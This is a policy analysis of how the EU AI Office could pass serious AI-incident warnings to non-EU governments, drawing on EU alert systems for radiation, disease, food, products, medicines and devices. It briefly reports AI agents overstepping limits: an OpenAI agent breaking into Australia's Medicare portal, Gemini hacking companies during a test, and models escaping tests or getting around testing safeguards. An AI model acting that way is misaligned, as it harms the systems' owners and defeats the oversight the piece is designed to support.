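No public source appears to show whether the AI Office heard about the Medicare breach before the Australian government did. The closest evidence is a Euractiv article of 18 September about which incidents OpenAI had reported to the Office. It doesn't mention Medicare, but it came out before that case was public, so the Office could have had a report that the journalist didn't know to ask about.

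I can't offer a useful guess here, and the law gives little guidance. A break-in outside the Union by an internal agent, with no lasting damage, raises nearly every known doubt about whether the reporting duty applies. OpenAI's lawyers could have concluded in good faith that the company didn't have to report it to Brussels.

If the Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches did apply, OpenAI's initial report would have been due by Monday 17 August at the latest, 24 days before the email to Services Australia. OpenAI had recorded the break-in by Wednesday 12 August.

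If a report had arrived that Monday, the Office could have telephoned the Australian government the same day. Confidentiality would have been less of an obstacle than in the Chilean waterworks case, because the recipient was the victim. OpenAI could hardly claim a legitimate interest in hiding a break-in from the server's owner. But the Office would have had no duty to call, and an official who wanted to would have had to find a contact there. Several existing channels might have provided one.

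### Arrangements with individual governments

The Commission already cooperates on AI with many of the governments it would most want to warn. The table lists the best-known arrangements with six of them. There may be newer or unpublished arrangements.

| Partner | Arrangement | Main subjects that bear on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Administrative arrangement between the AI Office and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, November 2024 | Exchange of information, joint testing, benchmarks, standards, safety research |
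| United States | Dialogue between the AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute, announced April 2024 | Tools, methods and benchmarks for evaluating models |
| Canada | Digital partnership, 2023; memorandum on AI, December 2025 | Use of AI in industry and public services, computing power, research |
| Japan | Digital partnership, 2022 | AI, as one of many digital subjects |
| South Korea | Digital partnership, 2022 | AI, as one of many digital subjects |
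| United Kingdom | Trade and Cooperation Agreement, applied since 2021 | Exchange of information on regulating new technologies; contact between cybersecurity teams |

Singapore's administrative arrangement is the most useful of these for incidents, because it connects the AI Office directly with a body that tests models, and "exchange of information" is broad enough to cover a short warning. An administrative arrangement is a working agreement between departments, usually not binding under international law, that can set out who talks to whom and what each side promises to keep confidential. But incident warnings aren't among the announced subjects, so an official in Brussels with a new report would have to decide that it counts as "information" before sharing it.

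The dialogue with the United States was always more academic. At the first meeting, in July 2024, the two sides discussed marking AI-generated content, public computing infrastructure and AI for purposes such as weather forecasting. The US AI Safety Institute has since been renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and it is unclear how much of the dialogue survives. This is a pity, because the two governments have unusual information to share. The AI Office could learn of an accident in San Francisco before the US government does. Most systemic-risk models come from American companies, yet no US federal law clearly requires those companies to report a breakout, as Fischer and Presta point out.

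The clause that comes closest to describing an alert is in the agreement with the UK. It provides for the team that protects the EU institutions' networks and its British counterpart to exchange timely information on general threats and vulnerabilities, on a voluntary basis. The AI Office would first have to pass its warning to the EU team. Because the clause is about computer security, it would suit an incident involving an out-of-control AI agent better than one involving a model that misjudges water pressure.

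None of the digital partnerships is binding, and it isn't clear that any arrangement in the table would satisfy Article 78(5) for a full incident report. That may not matter much for a bare warning. All six arrangements give the Office personal contacts. Officials who have met at a joint testing exercise know each other's names and can phone each other, which OpenAI did not manage with Services Australia. A country outside the table, such as Chile, would have to rely on an embassy or on a contact someone remembered from a conference.

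### The network of AI safety institutes

The AI Office also represents the EU in an international network of AI safety institutes. Governments agreed on the idea at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the network first met in San Francisco that November. The other founding members were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

When the British government announced the Seoul agreement, it said the institutes would share information about models' capabilities and risks and monitor "AI harms and safety incidents" where they occurred. In practice, the members have mostly worked on testing. They have run joint exercises to see whether laboratories in different countries get the same results from the same model, including in several languages and with agents. In December 2025 they renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement,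 Evaluation and Science, a name that fits the testing work but does not mention incidents.

The network would have been a natural route in the Medicare case, since the Office and Australia's institute both work within it. If the Office had sent a message in August, the institute would have had about a month's head start. Instead, the institute heard from its own government, nine days after OpenAI's email. It's unclear how much the institute could have done with the news, since it doesn't run Medicare's servers and would have had to find the right person at Services Australia, though that is easier from Canberra than from Brussels.

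The network has two limits as a channel for warnings. Members take part as scientific partners, and an institute that receives a warning may have no power to act on it or even to make a ministry read it. The membership is also small, and its founding members included only Kenya from Africa and no country from Latin America. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Virkkunen has called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations. The obvious first step would be to give the network a duty roster and a rule that every alert goes to all members the same day. These administrative changes could probably be in place long before any treaty.

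### The G7 and the channel between Washington and Beijing

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US, and the EU takes part in its meetings. In October 2023 its members adopted a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as part of the Hiroshima process. Companies that follow the code are expected to work towards sharing information and reporting incidents, including to governments. Since 2025 the OECD has published companies' own accounts of how they follow the code. These can include how a company says it would handle an incident, but they aren't a channel for reporting one.

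G7 leaders have aides, called sherpas, who prepare the summits and can reach each other quickly. A Commission official with an alarming report could send it through them. This would work best for an incident serious enough that a prime minister needs to hear of it, and the Medicare breach might not have met that threshold on the first day.

The US and China have a separate channel for AI incidents, which the US announced in September 2026 along with a bilateral dialogue on AI, according to Axios. A precedent is the 1971 agreement in which the US and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of an accident with a nuclear weapon that could lead to its detonation. Each side wanted to avoid mistaking the other's accident for an attack. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and broke into a Chinese power company, China could make the same mistake.

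American and Chinese companies train most of the world's leading models, so the two governments on this line have the most to report. The EU isn't a party to it, and a bilateral channel doesn't oblige either side to tell anyone else what it learns. A flaw that both governments knew about could still take Chile, or an EU member such as Portugal, by surprise.

### Notice from the company

The company can also tell a foreign government directly, as OpenAI eventually did. When an agent has broken into a system, this ought to be the fastest route if the company wants to warn the victim. The company can look up which server its agent attacked, while the AI Office would have to read about it in a report.

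Companies decide for themselves when to give notice. In a second example from Fischer and Presta, Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test that an outside laboratory ran. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. OpenAI has since promised to do better. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, described new internal measures to Australian members of parliament. Those promises can help the next victim if the company detects the break-in and finds a better address for its notice.

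Any other governments that publish statistics with similar software may have the same weakness that let the agent into the Medicare site. Promptly notifying the victim does not warn them, and OpenAI has no particular reason to know who they are. A regulator that receives reports from several companies is better placed to notice the pattern and warn governments whose sites no agent has visited yet. The AI Office's slower, more formal position is less of a handicap for these warnings than for notifying the victim.

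### The Finnish-Norwegian call

On 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched an appeal to keep the most advanced AI models under human control. The official text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), refers to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities.

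The signatories ask companies to test models before release and give qualified outside experts enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments and regional bodies to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also ask members of the United Nations to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

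Sources differ on how many countries signed. The Finnish president's office counted 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). A day later, the Dutch government published a list of leaders and ministers from 21 countries, plus the European Commission (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Uuk's newsletter, citing POLITICO, reports that 20 others joined Finland and Norway, for a total of 22. The figures are consistent if one country joined overnight and POLITICO counted the Commission as a signatory. The best figure is therefore 21 countries and the Commission.

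Commission President Ursula von der Leyen signed the call, so the institution that contains the AI Office has now publicly asked governments and regional bodies to share incident reports. The EU is the most important regional body with any to share. But a political appeal doesn't change Article 78, and the word "reports" is unfortunate because the Office can't send full reports to most of the other signatories without further agreements. It could start sending short alerts tomorrow, and the call would be a good reason to do so.

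Stanciuc also notes that the US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India were missing on 22 September. Their absence weakens the call as a basis for controlling the leading developers, most of which are in the US and China. It matters less for incident sharing, because a group that includes Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and the Commission would still have plenty to share, and France, as an EU member, would be within the AI Office's reach anyway.

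The Dutch list of 22 September includes the Australian prime minister, Albanese, among those who signed the promise. By then his office had known of the Medicare breach for about three days, and the public hadn't heard about it. Information Age describes emails in which staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. The government may have had good reasons for holding back, since Services Australia was still investigating and would not have wanted to advertise a weakness. Still, the delay suggests that governments will find it easier to call for shared reports than to send one about an embarrassing incident of their own in the first week, when it would be most useful to others.

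### Singapore's pilot

Finland and Norway held a virtual follow-up meeting of leaders on 28 October. There, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong of Singapore proposed a voluntary pilot for reporting AI failures across borders (EconoTimes, *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports*, 2026).

Under the AI Act, the developer of the model is the main source of information. Wong's pilot would instead collect reports of serious failures and near misses from the governments, businesses and others that use AI, and these could include events that no existing law requires anyone to report. Wong argued that users run into problems that developers' reports may not capture, and compared the pilot with aviation, where investigators learn from close calls as well as crashes.

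The summer's incidents support that argument. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, and the moderators of the German wiki were deleting pages months before OpenAI said anything publicly. Neither had a channel to foreign governments. But the pilot would not have helped with the Medicare portal during the summer, because Services Australia didn't know about the intrusion. It would have become useful in mid-September, when staff confirmed the weakness and could have described it to other governments with similar sites.

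Wong's design has a legal advantage that neither Wong nor the organisers seem to have stressed. If a Portuguese waterworks writes its own account of a flood and sends it to the pilot, the confidentiality rules in Article 78 don't apply, although the waterworks' contracts with suppliers may require secrecy. The Commission could receive the same account and compare it with the confidential report from the model's provider. It would then know that a warning about the flood revealed little that the waterworks hadn't already told others.

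Participants would first agree on categories of incident and the details to record. They would then look for secure ways to collect and exchange reports, and test them before deciding whether a wider arrangement would work. Smaller groups of interested countries could start on particular tasks. Wong said that any exchange should respect legitimate security and commercial sensitivities, which could allow participants to withhold quite a lot.

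The voluntary pilot's weak point is likely to be companies' motivation to report near misses. A company that reports one gets no benefit that its competitors don't also get, and it risks some embarrassment. Aviation overcame this partly by protecting people who reported, and it is not yet clear what the pilot would offer instead. Governments could begin by reporting failures in their own offices, which they can do without anyone else's consent.

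The pilot remains a proposal. In a joint statement after the meeting, Finland and Norway announced an expert-level process among interested countries on making AI safer and more secure. They gave no timetable and didn't say that anyone had accepted Singapore's idea.

### Canada's Technology Stability Board

Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. The November open letter in favor of tougher enforcement of the AI Act also included a request for the EU to back this board, according to Uuk. This suggests the EU had not yet done so. Uuk summarizes the letter without explaining how the board would work or whether it would handle incidents.

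Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, chaired the Financial Stability Board from 2011 to 2018. The G20 set up the board in 2009, after banks in one country turned out to hold the bad debts of another. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators to look for weaknesses in the financial system. It can't give orders to its members, and relies on published standards and on members reviewing each other's performance.

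A similar board for AI would meet some of the AI Office's needs. Because its members would be regulators, it would avoid the question of whether a scientific institute may receive confidential reports. The Financial Stability Board also reaches about 70 non-member jurisdictions through regional groups, and Chile belongs to the group for the Americas. An AI board with similar groups could give a country without an AI regulator a known contact and a seat at some meetings.

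A stability board for AI would be poorly suited to urgent warnings, however, unless its founders added a system for sending them. Financial regulators on the Financial Stability Board meet to discuss slow-building dangers such as excessive lending. When a bank fails on a Sunday night, the central banks that have to act call each other directly. An AI board could study why models keep escaping from tests and agree on who calls whom, but people on duty in each country would have to handle the calls.

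### Washington's objections

The US government opposes international regulation of AI, arguing that it would hold back innovation. According to Uuk's October newsletter, Virkkunen acknowledged this opposition at a conference in autumn 2026 and replied that well-designed rules support innovation because people adopt technology they trust. President Trump had dismissed fears of an existential risk from AI as a "hoax". The Commission said it would still keep seeking an international agreement.

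The United States also has an older objection, about who would be in charge. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. This objection applies to the UN body in the Finnish-Norwegian call, and perhaps to a Canadian board if it looked like a regulator.

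Neither objection has much force against a warning. An alert that a certain model has burst the pumps in Portugal doesn't require a company to do anything, delay a product or give an international body authority over anyone. The US government accepted that rivals can usefully tell each other about accidents when it set up an incident channel with China. In replying about trust, Virkkunen defends regulation in general, and so accepts that the argument is about regulation. Virkkunen made a better point in November by warning, according to Uuk, that incidents like the Hugging Face hack are often international and likely to recur.

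A more serious American worry would be that each additional government that reads a report could leak a trade secret or a method of attack. Most of the reports the AI Office receives will concern American companies, and some of the other governments have companies of their own that want to catch up. The worry is reasonable for full reports but much weaker for short alerts.

After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, the Commission renewed its push for a global AI pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN, hoping that the new Congress would help. Von der Leyen said that working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global rules, though it would take time. Progress may be slow because the president conducts foreign policy and can veto legislation. The G20 could move sooner. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement during the UK's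 coming presidency of the group, according to Stanciuc.

The AI Office is entitled to reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google because they sell in Europe, whether or not the US signs anything. The Commission and the 21 countries behind the Finnish-Norwegian call could therefore exchange contact details and start sending each other short warnings based on those reports without waiting for the US to agree.

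## How other Union alert systems reach non-member states

The Commission and the Union's agencies already help warn non-member states about radiation, disease, unsafe food, dangerous consumer goods, medicines and medical devices. If a European factory ships contaminated baby food to Chile, the Commission has to tell the Chilean government, but it has no such duty when an AI model sold in Europe causes pumps to burst.

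| System | What sets off a warning inside the Union | Who passes it outside | Who receives it there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation: ECURIE | A government decides on widespread measures to protect its public | The country of the accident; the Commission, for neighbours that have joined | States the radiation may reach; the International Atomic Energy Agency, which tells the rest |
| Disease: Early Warning and Response System | A threat that may affect several member states and need a joint response | National health authorities | The World Health Organization, which tells other states |
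| Food: Rapid Alert System for Food and Feed | A serious risk from food or animal feed | The Commission | Countries that received the product; a global network of food authorities |
| Consumer goods: Safety Gate | An authority or a company acts against a dangerous product | The Commission | Anyone, through a public website; Canada and China get more |
| Medicines: EudraVigilance | A suspected side effect | The European Medicines Agency | The World Health Organization |
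| Medical devices: regulators' exchange | A serious concern or trend, often before any recall | The regulator that noticed it | Other participating regulators |

### Radiation

After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, the member states agreed to warn each other of nuclear emergencies through the European Community Urgent Radiological Information Exchange, or ECURIE. Under the Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 14 December 1987* (1987), a member state that decides on widespread measures to protect its public, such as telling people to stay indoors, must "forthwith" notify the Commission and the member states likely to be affected, and give its reasons. The Commission must then immediately forward the notice to all the other member states.

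The decision requires contact points that are available around the clock and regular tests of the procedures, but it sets no deadline in hours. Recipients may use the information freely unless the sender provided it in confidence.

The 1987 decision obliges the Commission to tell member states about nuclear accidents abroad, but not to tell foreign governments about accidents in the Union. Warnings reach non-member states in two other ways. The narrower is an agreement that lets them join ECURIE. According to Gaois, an Irish database of legal terms, the parties signed it in January 2003, but it did not enter into force until April 2016.

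Membership is still mostly limited to Europe. *The European Radiological Data Exchange Platform* (De Cort, 2018) lists Switzerland, Norway and North Macedonia as full members and Iceland, Montenegro, Serbia and Türkiye as candidates. A law to ratify the agreement has since come before the National Assembly of Serbia. Members share an online platform that, according to the European Commission's *European Community Urgent Radiological Information Exchange (ECURIE)*, may also carry urgent news of other events with possible radiological consequences.

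The wider route is the 1986 early-notification convention. It applies when an accident releases, or will probably release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect another state's safety. The country where the accident happens can notify other states either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body.

Article 4 of the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) then requires the IAEA to inform all the parties, its member states and any other state that may be affected. The IAEA also keeps an up-to-date list of contact points, so an official in an EU member state with a failing reactor doesn't need to know whom to call in a non-member state.

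Under the convention, the notifying state sends the data "as then available", including the assumed cause if the real one has not been established, and adds to them later. Article 3 makes notification voluntary for accidents below the threshold.

ECURIE worked on 4 June 2008, when the Krško nuclear plant in Slovenia lost some of its coolant. Slovenia reported the leak, the Commission alerted every member state the same evening, and the operators shut the reactor down without any release. But Slovenia also notified some of its neighbours separately, including Austria, and mistakenly used a form meant for exercises, which displeased Austria's environment minister. Regular drills would give the planners of an AI alert system their best chance of finding such errors.

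A worse failure came in the autumn of 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, at levels too low to hurt anyone there. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that any accident had happened there. No state ever sent a notification, so Europeans knew about the cloud only from their own instruments. The convention did not cover this situation because it puts the duty to notify on the country where the accident happened.

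Member states also send the Commission their radiation readings. Balboni (2022), in *Nuclear Safety and Security in Europe*, points out that if a member state hid a serious accident, the Commission could still inform people in the Union and in neighbouring countries. The AI Office has no comparable instruments.

### Disease

The Early Warning and Response System, based on Regulation (EU) 2022/2371, connects the Commission, the national health authorities and the Union's disease control agency. National authorities or the Commission must send an alert when a threat meets all three of these conditions: it is, or may become, unusual, deadly, fast-growing or beyond what a country can handle; it affects or may affect more than one member state; and it may need a coordinated response from the Union.

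The regulation sets no time limit in hours. *Alert notifications in the EWRS*, a rule made under the previous law, required authorities to send an alert within 24 hours of first becoming aware of a threat, even if details were missing. It is unclear whether that limit still applies. In the UK, which has left the Union, public health bodies must tell a single national contact point within 24 hours, according to the UK Health Security Agency's *UK Focal Point communications protocol on serious cross-border threats to health*. The UK's trade agreement with the Union allows the Union to give British officials temporary access to its system for a particular threat.

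Otherwise, only the authorities have access, and they can send sensitive details separately from the alert. If a traveller with a dangerous infection has passed through two countries, officials can send the traveller's name and contact details in a selective message that only those two countries can read. The other countries still get the alert. The system erases selective messages within 14 days.

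Member states warn the rest of the world through the International Health Regulations, a treaty administered by the World Health Organization (WHO). A state has 48 hours to assess a suspicious event and, if it may be an international emergency, another 24 hours to notify the WHO. The WHO then sends other states, in confidence, the information they need to respond. States must also, as far as they can, report risks they discover outside their territory, so Portugal could report an outbreak in Chile after an infected traveller arrives from there.

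The two systems are not fully connected, so the 2022 regulation requires a national authority that notifies the WHO of such an event to alert its Union partners at the same time. This prevents officials from failing to send one of the alerts because each assumes a colleague has done so.

On 9 January 2020 the Commission opened an alert about a cluster of pneumonia cases in the Chinese city of Wuhan. France confirmed Europe's first cases of what became Covid-19 on 24 January, so the member states had about two weeks' notice. Most did little with it. The alert worked, but officials also have to believe a warning, and they are less likely to believe one about a danger they have never seen before.

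### Whether the Union itself joins the treaty

The Union's legal position differs between the nuclear and health systems. Only states can be parties to the International Health Regulations, so the Commission can start an alert among the member states, but a member state such as France or Portugal has to notify the WHO. The regulations do allow members of regional organisations to apply common rules among themselves.

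The nuclear convention allows regional organisations such as Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, to join. Euratom is legally separate from the Union but has the same members, and the Commission runs it. Under Article 12(5) of the convention, a regional organisation has the rights and duties of a party within its field of competence, and must declare the extent of that competence when it joins. It gets no vote in addition to those of its member states, which removes one reason for other governments to object.

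Euratom took twenty years to join. The European Commission adopted the necessary decision, *Commission Decision of 25 November 2005* (2005), with the declaration of competence attached. Membership took effect on 14 December 2006, according to Farmer (2012), in *International Conventions and Cooperation*. Balboni attributes the delay to a dispute between the Commission and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, over how much authority Euratom had over nuclear safety. The two institutions took a case about a related convention to the Court of Justice, which interpreted Euratom's powers broadly in 2002.

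For AI models, the nuclear position suits the Union much better because reports on systemic-risk models go to the AI Office. When a reactor leaks or a hospital finds a strange virus, a national authority usually knows first, so it makes sense for a treaty between states to make them responsible for notification. If only states could join an AI convention, Portugal might have a duty to notify Chile of an incident described in a report that Portuguese officials had never seen.

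The AI Office has no legal personality, so it couldn't join a convention, but the Union could. The Union already signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI in 2024. The dispute over competence might also be shorter this time, because Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive powers to supervise general-purpose models. Some disagreement would remain, because member states are still responsible for national security and some of the worst incidents will look like attacks.

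If states insisted on a treaty for states alone, the Union could still take part, but the AI Office would have to pass each notifiable report through a member state. That would add a step and an argument about which member state should send the notices.

### Food

The Rapid Alert System for Food and Feed (RASFF) has a rule for informing non-member states, which the AI Act lacks. The rule comes from Article 50 of Regulation (EC) No 178/2002, the Union's general food law. A network member that learns of a serious health risk from food or feed must immediately notify the Commission, which informs the other members. The implementing rules give national authorities at most 48 hours for an alert and the Commission another 24. If the food has already been sent to a non-member state, paragraph 4 requires the Commission to give that country "the appropriate information".

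A non-member country can receive alerts without signing an agreement. Full participation in the network, however, requires one under paragraph 6. The agreement must provide for reciprocity, so that the outside country shares its own alerts, and for confidentiality rules equivalent to the Union's. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein take part. Chile does not, but it would still be told about a bad shipment.

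The wider reading of Article 78 would let the AI Office divide its information in much the same way. But it would only allow the warning, whereas the food law requires it.

Article 52 of the food law also settles in advance most of the disclosure questions that an AI company would want to dispute. The public generally has access to the product's identity, the nature of the risk and the measures taken, so a food company can't delay a warning by claiming that its product's name is secret. Professional secrecy protects other information in justified cases, unless it must be disclosed to protect people's health.

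Each authority in the network has a single contact point, which sends notifications through a restricted online platform, as the European Commission's *About the notifications* explains. Before it sends one, inspectors have usually tested the product, or a company has found the problem in its own checks. The Commission screens each food alert for a real safety risk and enough evidence.

The European Commission's *2025 Annual Report Alert & Cooperation Network* (2026) counts 10,490 notifications in 2025, or about 42 per working day. That total includes notifications about matters such as illegal trade in puppies. RASFF alone accounted for 5,250 notifications in 2024, according to FreshPlaza's *Fresh produce and nuts lead EU food safety alerts in 2024*, and its count rose another 2% in 2025.

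An instructive recent case began in late November 2025, when routine checks after the installation of new equipment at a Nestlé factory in Nunspeet, the Netherlands, found traces of cereulide, a bacterial toxin, in infant formula. Nestlé stopped production and, on 10 December, notified the Dutch authorities and the Commission. At that point, the problem seemed limited to that factory.

In January, notifications arrived from Germany, France and Ireland about other products. By combining them, the authorities and the companies traced the toxin to an ingredient that several manufacturers used, an oil from a Chinese supplier. The incident eventually affected more than 60 countries. The Commission worked with the secretariat of INFOSAN, the International Food Safety Authorities Network, which the WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization run together. INFOSAN is voluntary and has contacts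 in nearly every country, including many that have no agreement with the EU on food alerts.

On 24 February 2026, 76 days after Nestlé's notice, the European Commission adopted emergency controls on the oil. Nobody confirmed any severe illness. The Commission treats the case as proof that its system works, which is roughly fair, although the amounts of toxin were very small and may not have been enough to cause acute symptoms. The same delay could have been much more harmful with a stronger toxin.

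Like that oil, a systemic-risk model goes into dozens of firms' products under different names, and the first report may come from only one of those firms. If a pump controller fails in Portugal and a dosing system fails in a Polish dairy, nobody will see the connection unless both reports name the underlying model and reach the same office. The Dutch notice in December was also useful before anyone knew the cause. An AI Office that waited for the root-cause analysis would have given its first warning in January at the earliest.

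Fast alerts can be wrong and harm producers, as happened to Spanish farmers in 2011. During an outbreak of a dangerous strain of *E. coli*, German authorities blamed cucumbers from Spain, and an alert went out across Europe. Further tests showed that the cucumbers carried a different strain. The source was sprouts grown from Egyptian fenugreek seeds. The outbreak killed more than 50 people, and the Union paid over €200 million to vegetable growers whose sales had collapsed.

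An AI company accused by mistake would suffer in the same way, and its lawyers will certainly cite the cucumber case. The German authorities treated a preliminary laboratory result as more certain than it was. They would have done far less damage if they had described cucumbers as one possible source under investigation, although some shops would no doubt have stopped selling them anyway.

In October 2025, Slovenian inspectors found paracetamol in pickled cucumbers from India. The authorities treated this as a safety incident and took the cucumbers off the market, although nobody could say exactly how dangerous it was or how the drug had got there. Scientists worked on the explanations later.

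### Consumer goods

Safety Gate is the Union's alert system for dangerous products other than food, such as toys, chargers and cosmetics. Under Regulation (EU) 2023/988, the general law on product safety, national authorities must notify it of measures that they or companies take against a product that poses a serious risk. Because somebody has decided by then that the product is dangerous, false alarms should be rarer than in the food system, but the warnings also come later.

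Safety Gate carried 4,671 alerts in 2025, the most since it started in 2003 (European Commission, *Commission's 2025 Safety Gate Report shows increased action against dangerous products*, 2026). Authorities also reported 5,794 follow-up measures (Agence Europe, *2025, a record year for hazard alerts on products entering EU*, 2026). A single alert often leads authorities elsewhere to find the same product in local shops.

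The Commission publishes the main facts of these alerts on a website, so a Chilean official can read them without an agreement, an account or a contact in Brussels. For many products, this is probably the system's most useful service to outsiders. Public posting would suit an AI incident that the company no longer wants to keep confidential, but it would be a bad way to share details of a weakness that attackers could still exploit.

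Article 40 of the regulation allows the Commission to share more information with foreign authorities. Since 2018, the Commission has had a working arrangement with Canada, based on the EU-Canada trade agreement, to exchange selected information about dangerous products. Canadians and Europeans buy many of the same goods, so a defect found in one market may also cause harm in the other.

China's arrangement, which dates from 2006, is meant instead to stop dangerous goods at their source, which only the Chinese authorities can do. The Commission sends them information about dangerous goods made in China, and they look for the factory and report back on what they did.

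The case of Chinese-made sofas that burned people's skin shows why the source matters. Manufacturers had packed the sofas with sachets of dimethyl fumarate, a chemical that prevents mould during shipping. National authorities first dealt with the sofas and with shoes through alerts on particular products. These alerts were correct but did not cover most of the danger, which was in the sachets. In March 2009 the Commission had the member states ban all products containing the chemical.

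In an AI Office alert, the equivalent of the Chinese factory is the model's developer, which is usually in California. An American agency can visit the developer, question its engineers and learn which other customers are having problems, so warning the American government could do more good than warning a government whose waterworks only use the model. Chile still needs its own copy of the alert, because its pumps will run the old version until somebody switches them off or the company corrects the model.

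### Medicines

The European Medicines Agency collects reports of suspected side effects in a database called EudraVigilance. Companies have 15 days to report a serious reaction and 90 days to report any other. Under Article 28c of Regulation (EC) No 726/2004, the Agency must promptly make the reports of reactions in the Union available to the WHO. It must also tell the WHO about measures taken in the Union that may affect public health in non-member states.

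This is the only one of the six systems that routinely sends individual reports in bulk to a global body, more than a million a year. The reports go into a worldwide database at a WHO centre in Uppsala, Sweden, where regulators from other countries can search them. They leave out patients' names. They mainly record which medicine somebody took and what happened next, so they contain few trade secrets, and a company can do little to stop them from leaving the Union.

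Pooling side-effect reports from many countries can reveal dangers that no single country would notice. By 22 March 2021, EudraVigilance held 86 reports of rare blood clots in the brain or abdomen after AstraZeneca's Covid vaccine, which about 25 million people in Europe had received. At that rate of one report for every 290,000 people, a country that had vaccinated 300,000 might have seen a single case and attributed it to chance. On 7 April, the European Medicines Agency listed the clots as a very rare side effect, and advisers to the WHO called a link plausible the same day.

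Pooling reports could also help with AI incidents, particularly small failures that seem unimportant one at a time. But the AI Office receives reports only on serious incidents, from a few dozen companies at most. It would have tens of reports to pool, compared with the medicines agency's millions, so a statistical signal would take years to appear. A shared database would be useful for research, but Chile would not have learned about the pumps from it.

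### Medical devices

The Union's law on medical devices, Regulation (EU) 2017/745, most closely resembles the AI Act's rules on incidents. Manufacturers have 2 days to report a serious threat to public health, 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in someone's health, and 15 days for other serious incidents. The Code's timetable for models uses the same numbers. Article 109 of the regulation also permits exchanges of confidential information with foreign regulators, in almost the same words as Article 78 of the AI Act.

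Medical device regulators rely on that kind of permission to exchange confidential reports through the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, which brings together authorities from the Union, the United States, Japan, Canada, Australia, Brazil and several other countries. The reports cover serious concerns and possible trends, including those that have not yet led to a recall. An authority can therefore tell the others that a heart pump seems to be failing too often before it has confirmed the problem.

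The scandal over breast implants from the French company Poly Implant Prothèse is an argument for sharing such suspicions early. France halted sales at the end of March 2010, after inspectors found that the company had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone. Within days, British and Australian regulators told surgeons to stop using them. But the company had been selling the implants in dozens of countries for years, and reports of ruptures had begun to mount well before the inspection. Foreign regulators received no warning at that earlier stage, when the French had seen a worrying number of ruptures but could not explain them.

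The exchange took its current form only in 2015, so it doesn't prove that an earlier one would have saved anyone. But it shows that regulators, including those of rival powers, can agree to share unproven suspicions about named companies if they keep them confidential. It is the best existing precedent for sharing reports of near misses with AI models. However, it depends on each member having a device regulator with staff who understand the reports, and few countries have an equivalent regulator for AI.

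### What carries over to AI

ECURIE's trigger would be the easiest of these for the AI Office to adopt. Under ECURIE, a government that tells its own people to take precautions has to tell its neighbours at once. If the Office advised Portuguese waterworks to switch their pumps to manual control, it would send the same advice to other countries that day, without a separate decision about whether to warn them. This rule needs no severity scale and no agreed definition of a dangerous model. Its weakness is that the Office might delay its advice to avoid causing wider alarm.

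The AI Office would also resemble the nuclear system in its workload. Food officials get plenty of practice because they handle dozens of notifications every working day. An office that sends three or four alerts a year gets almost none, and its contact list goes out of date between alerts as people change jobs. Regular drills matter more for a rarely used system, and they cost little. *Commission met its nuclear safety responsibilities under Euratom Treaty*, a report on an audit of the Commission's nuclear work, lists running and developing ECURIE among the Commission's duties, so the Commission, which contains the AI Office, already knows how to keep such a system ready.

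The rule about destinations is hard to apply to AI models. Food is shipped in containers with documents, so "dispatched to a third country" has a clear meaning, and in the formula case investigators could trace the tins to more than 60 countries. A model on a Californian server is available in every country the company serves from the moment of release. The company can look up its direct customers' billing countries, but it may not know where those customers sell the products they build with the model.

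The AI Office therefore couldn't wait for a list of affected countries. Like the IAEA, it would have to notify everyone who might be affected, which for a popular model means nearly every government. A false alarm would reach all of them too, and the party to compensate would be a single wealthy company with many lawyers, rather than a country like Spain. Wide circulation also makes it harder to keep a method of attack secret, so a notice to every government has to contain less detail than one sent to the three countries that received a bad shipment.

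A provider that runs its model on its own servers can correct it, or block a dangerous use, for all its customers worldwide within hours, whereas a food company can't remove a toxin from tins already in people's kitchens. Sometimes that will make a foreign alert almost unnecessary, though officials abroad would still want to check whether the fault had done damage before the correction. Downloaded copies of a model are a worse problem than contaminated food because they don't expire, while families eventually finish or throw away a bad batch of formula.

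In most of these fields, the Commission also gets help from international bodies. The IAEA, the WHO and the INFOSAN secretariat keep the contact lists, relay messages and speak to governments that the Commission hardly knows. No such body exists for AI. Until governments create one, the AI Office would have to keep its own list of contacts in some 170 countries outside the Union and occasionally call a few of them to check that the numbers still work.

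## How an alert could be written to leave the Union

Once the AI Office has reached the right person in a foreign government, such as Chile's, it needs to send an alert separate from the company's own report, because it is not allowed to share the company's secrets with that government. The alert might be half a page long, with enough information for the government to act on but little that would do damage if it leaked.

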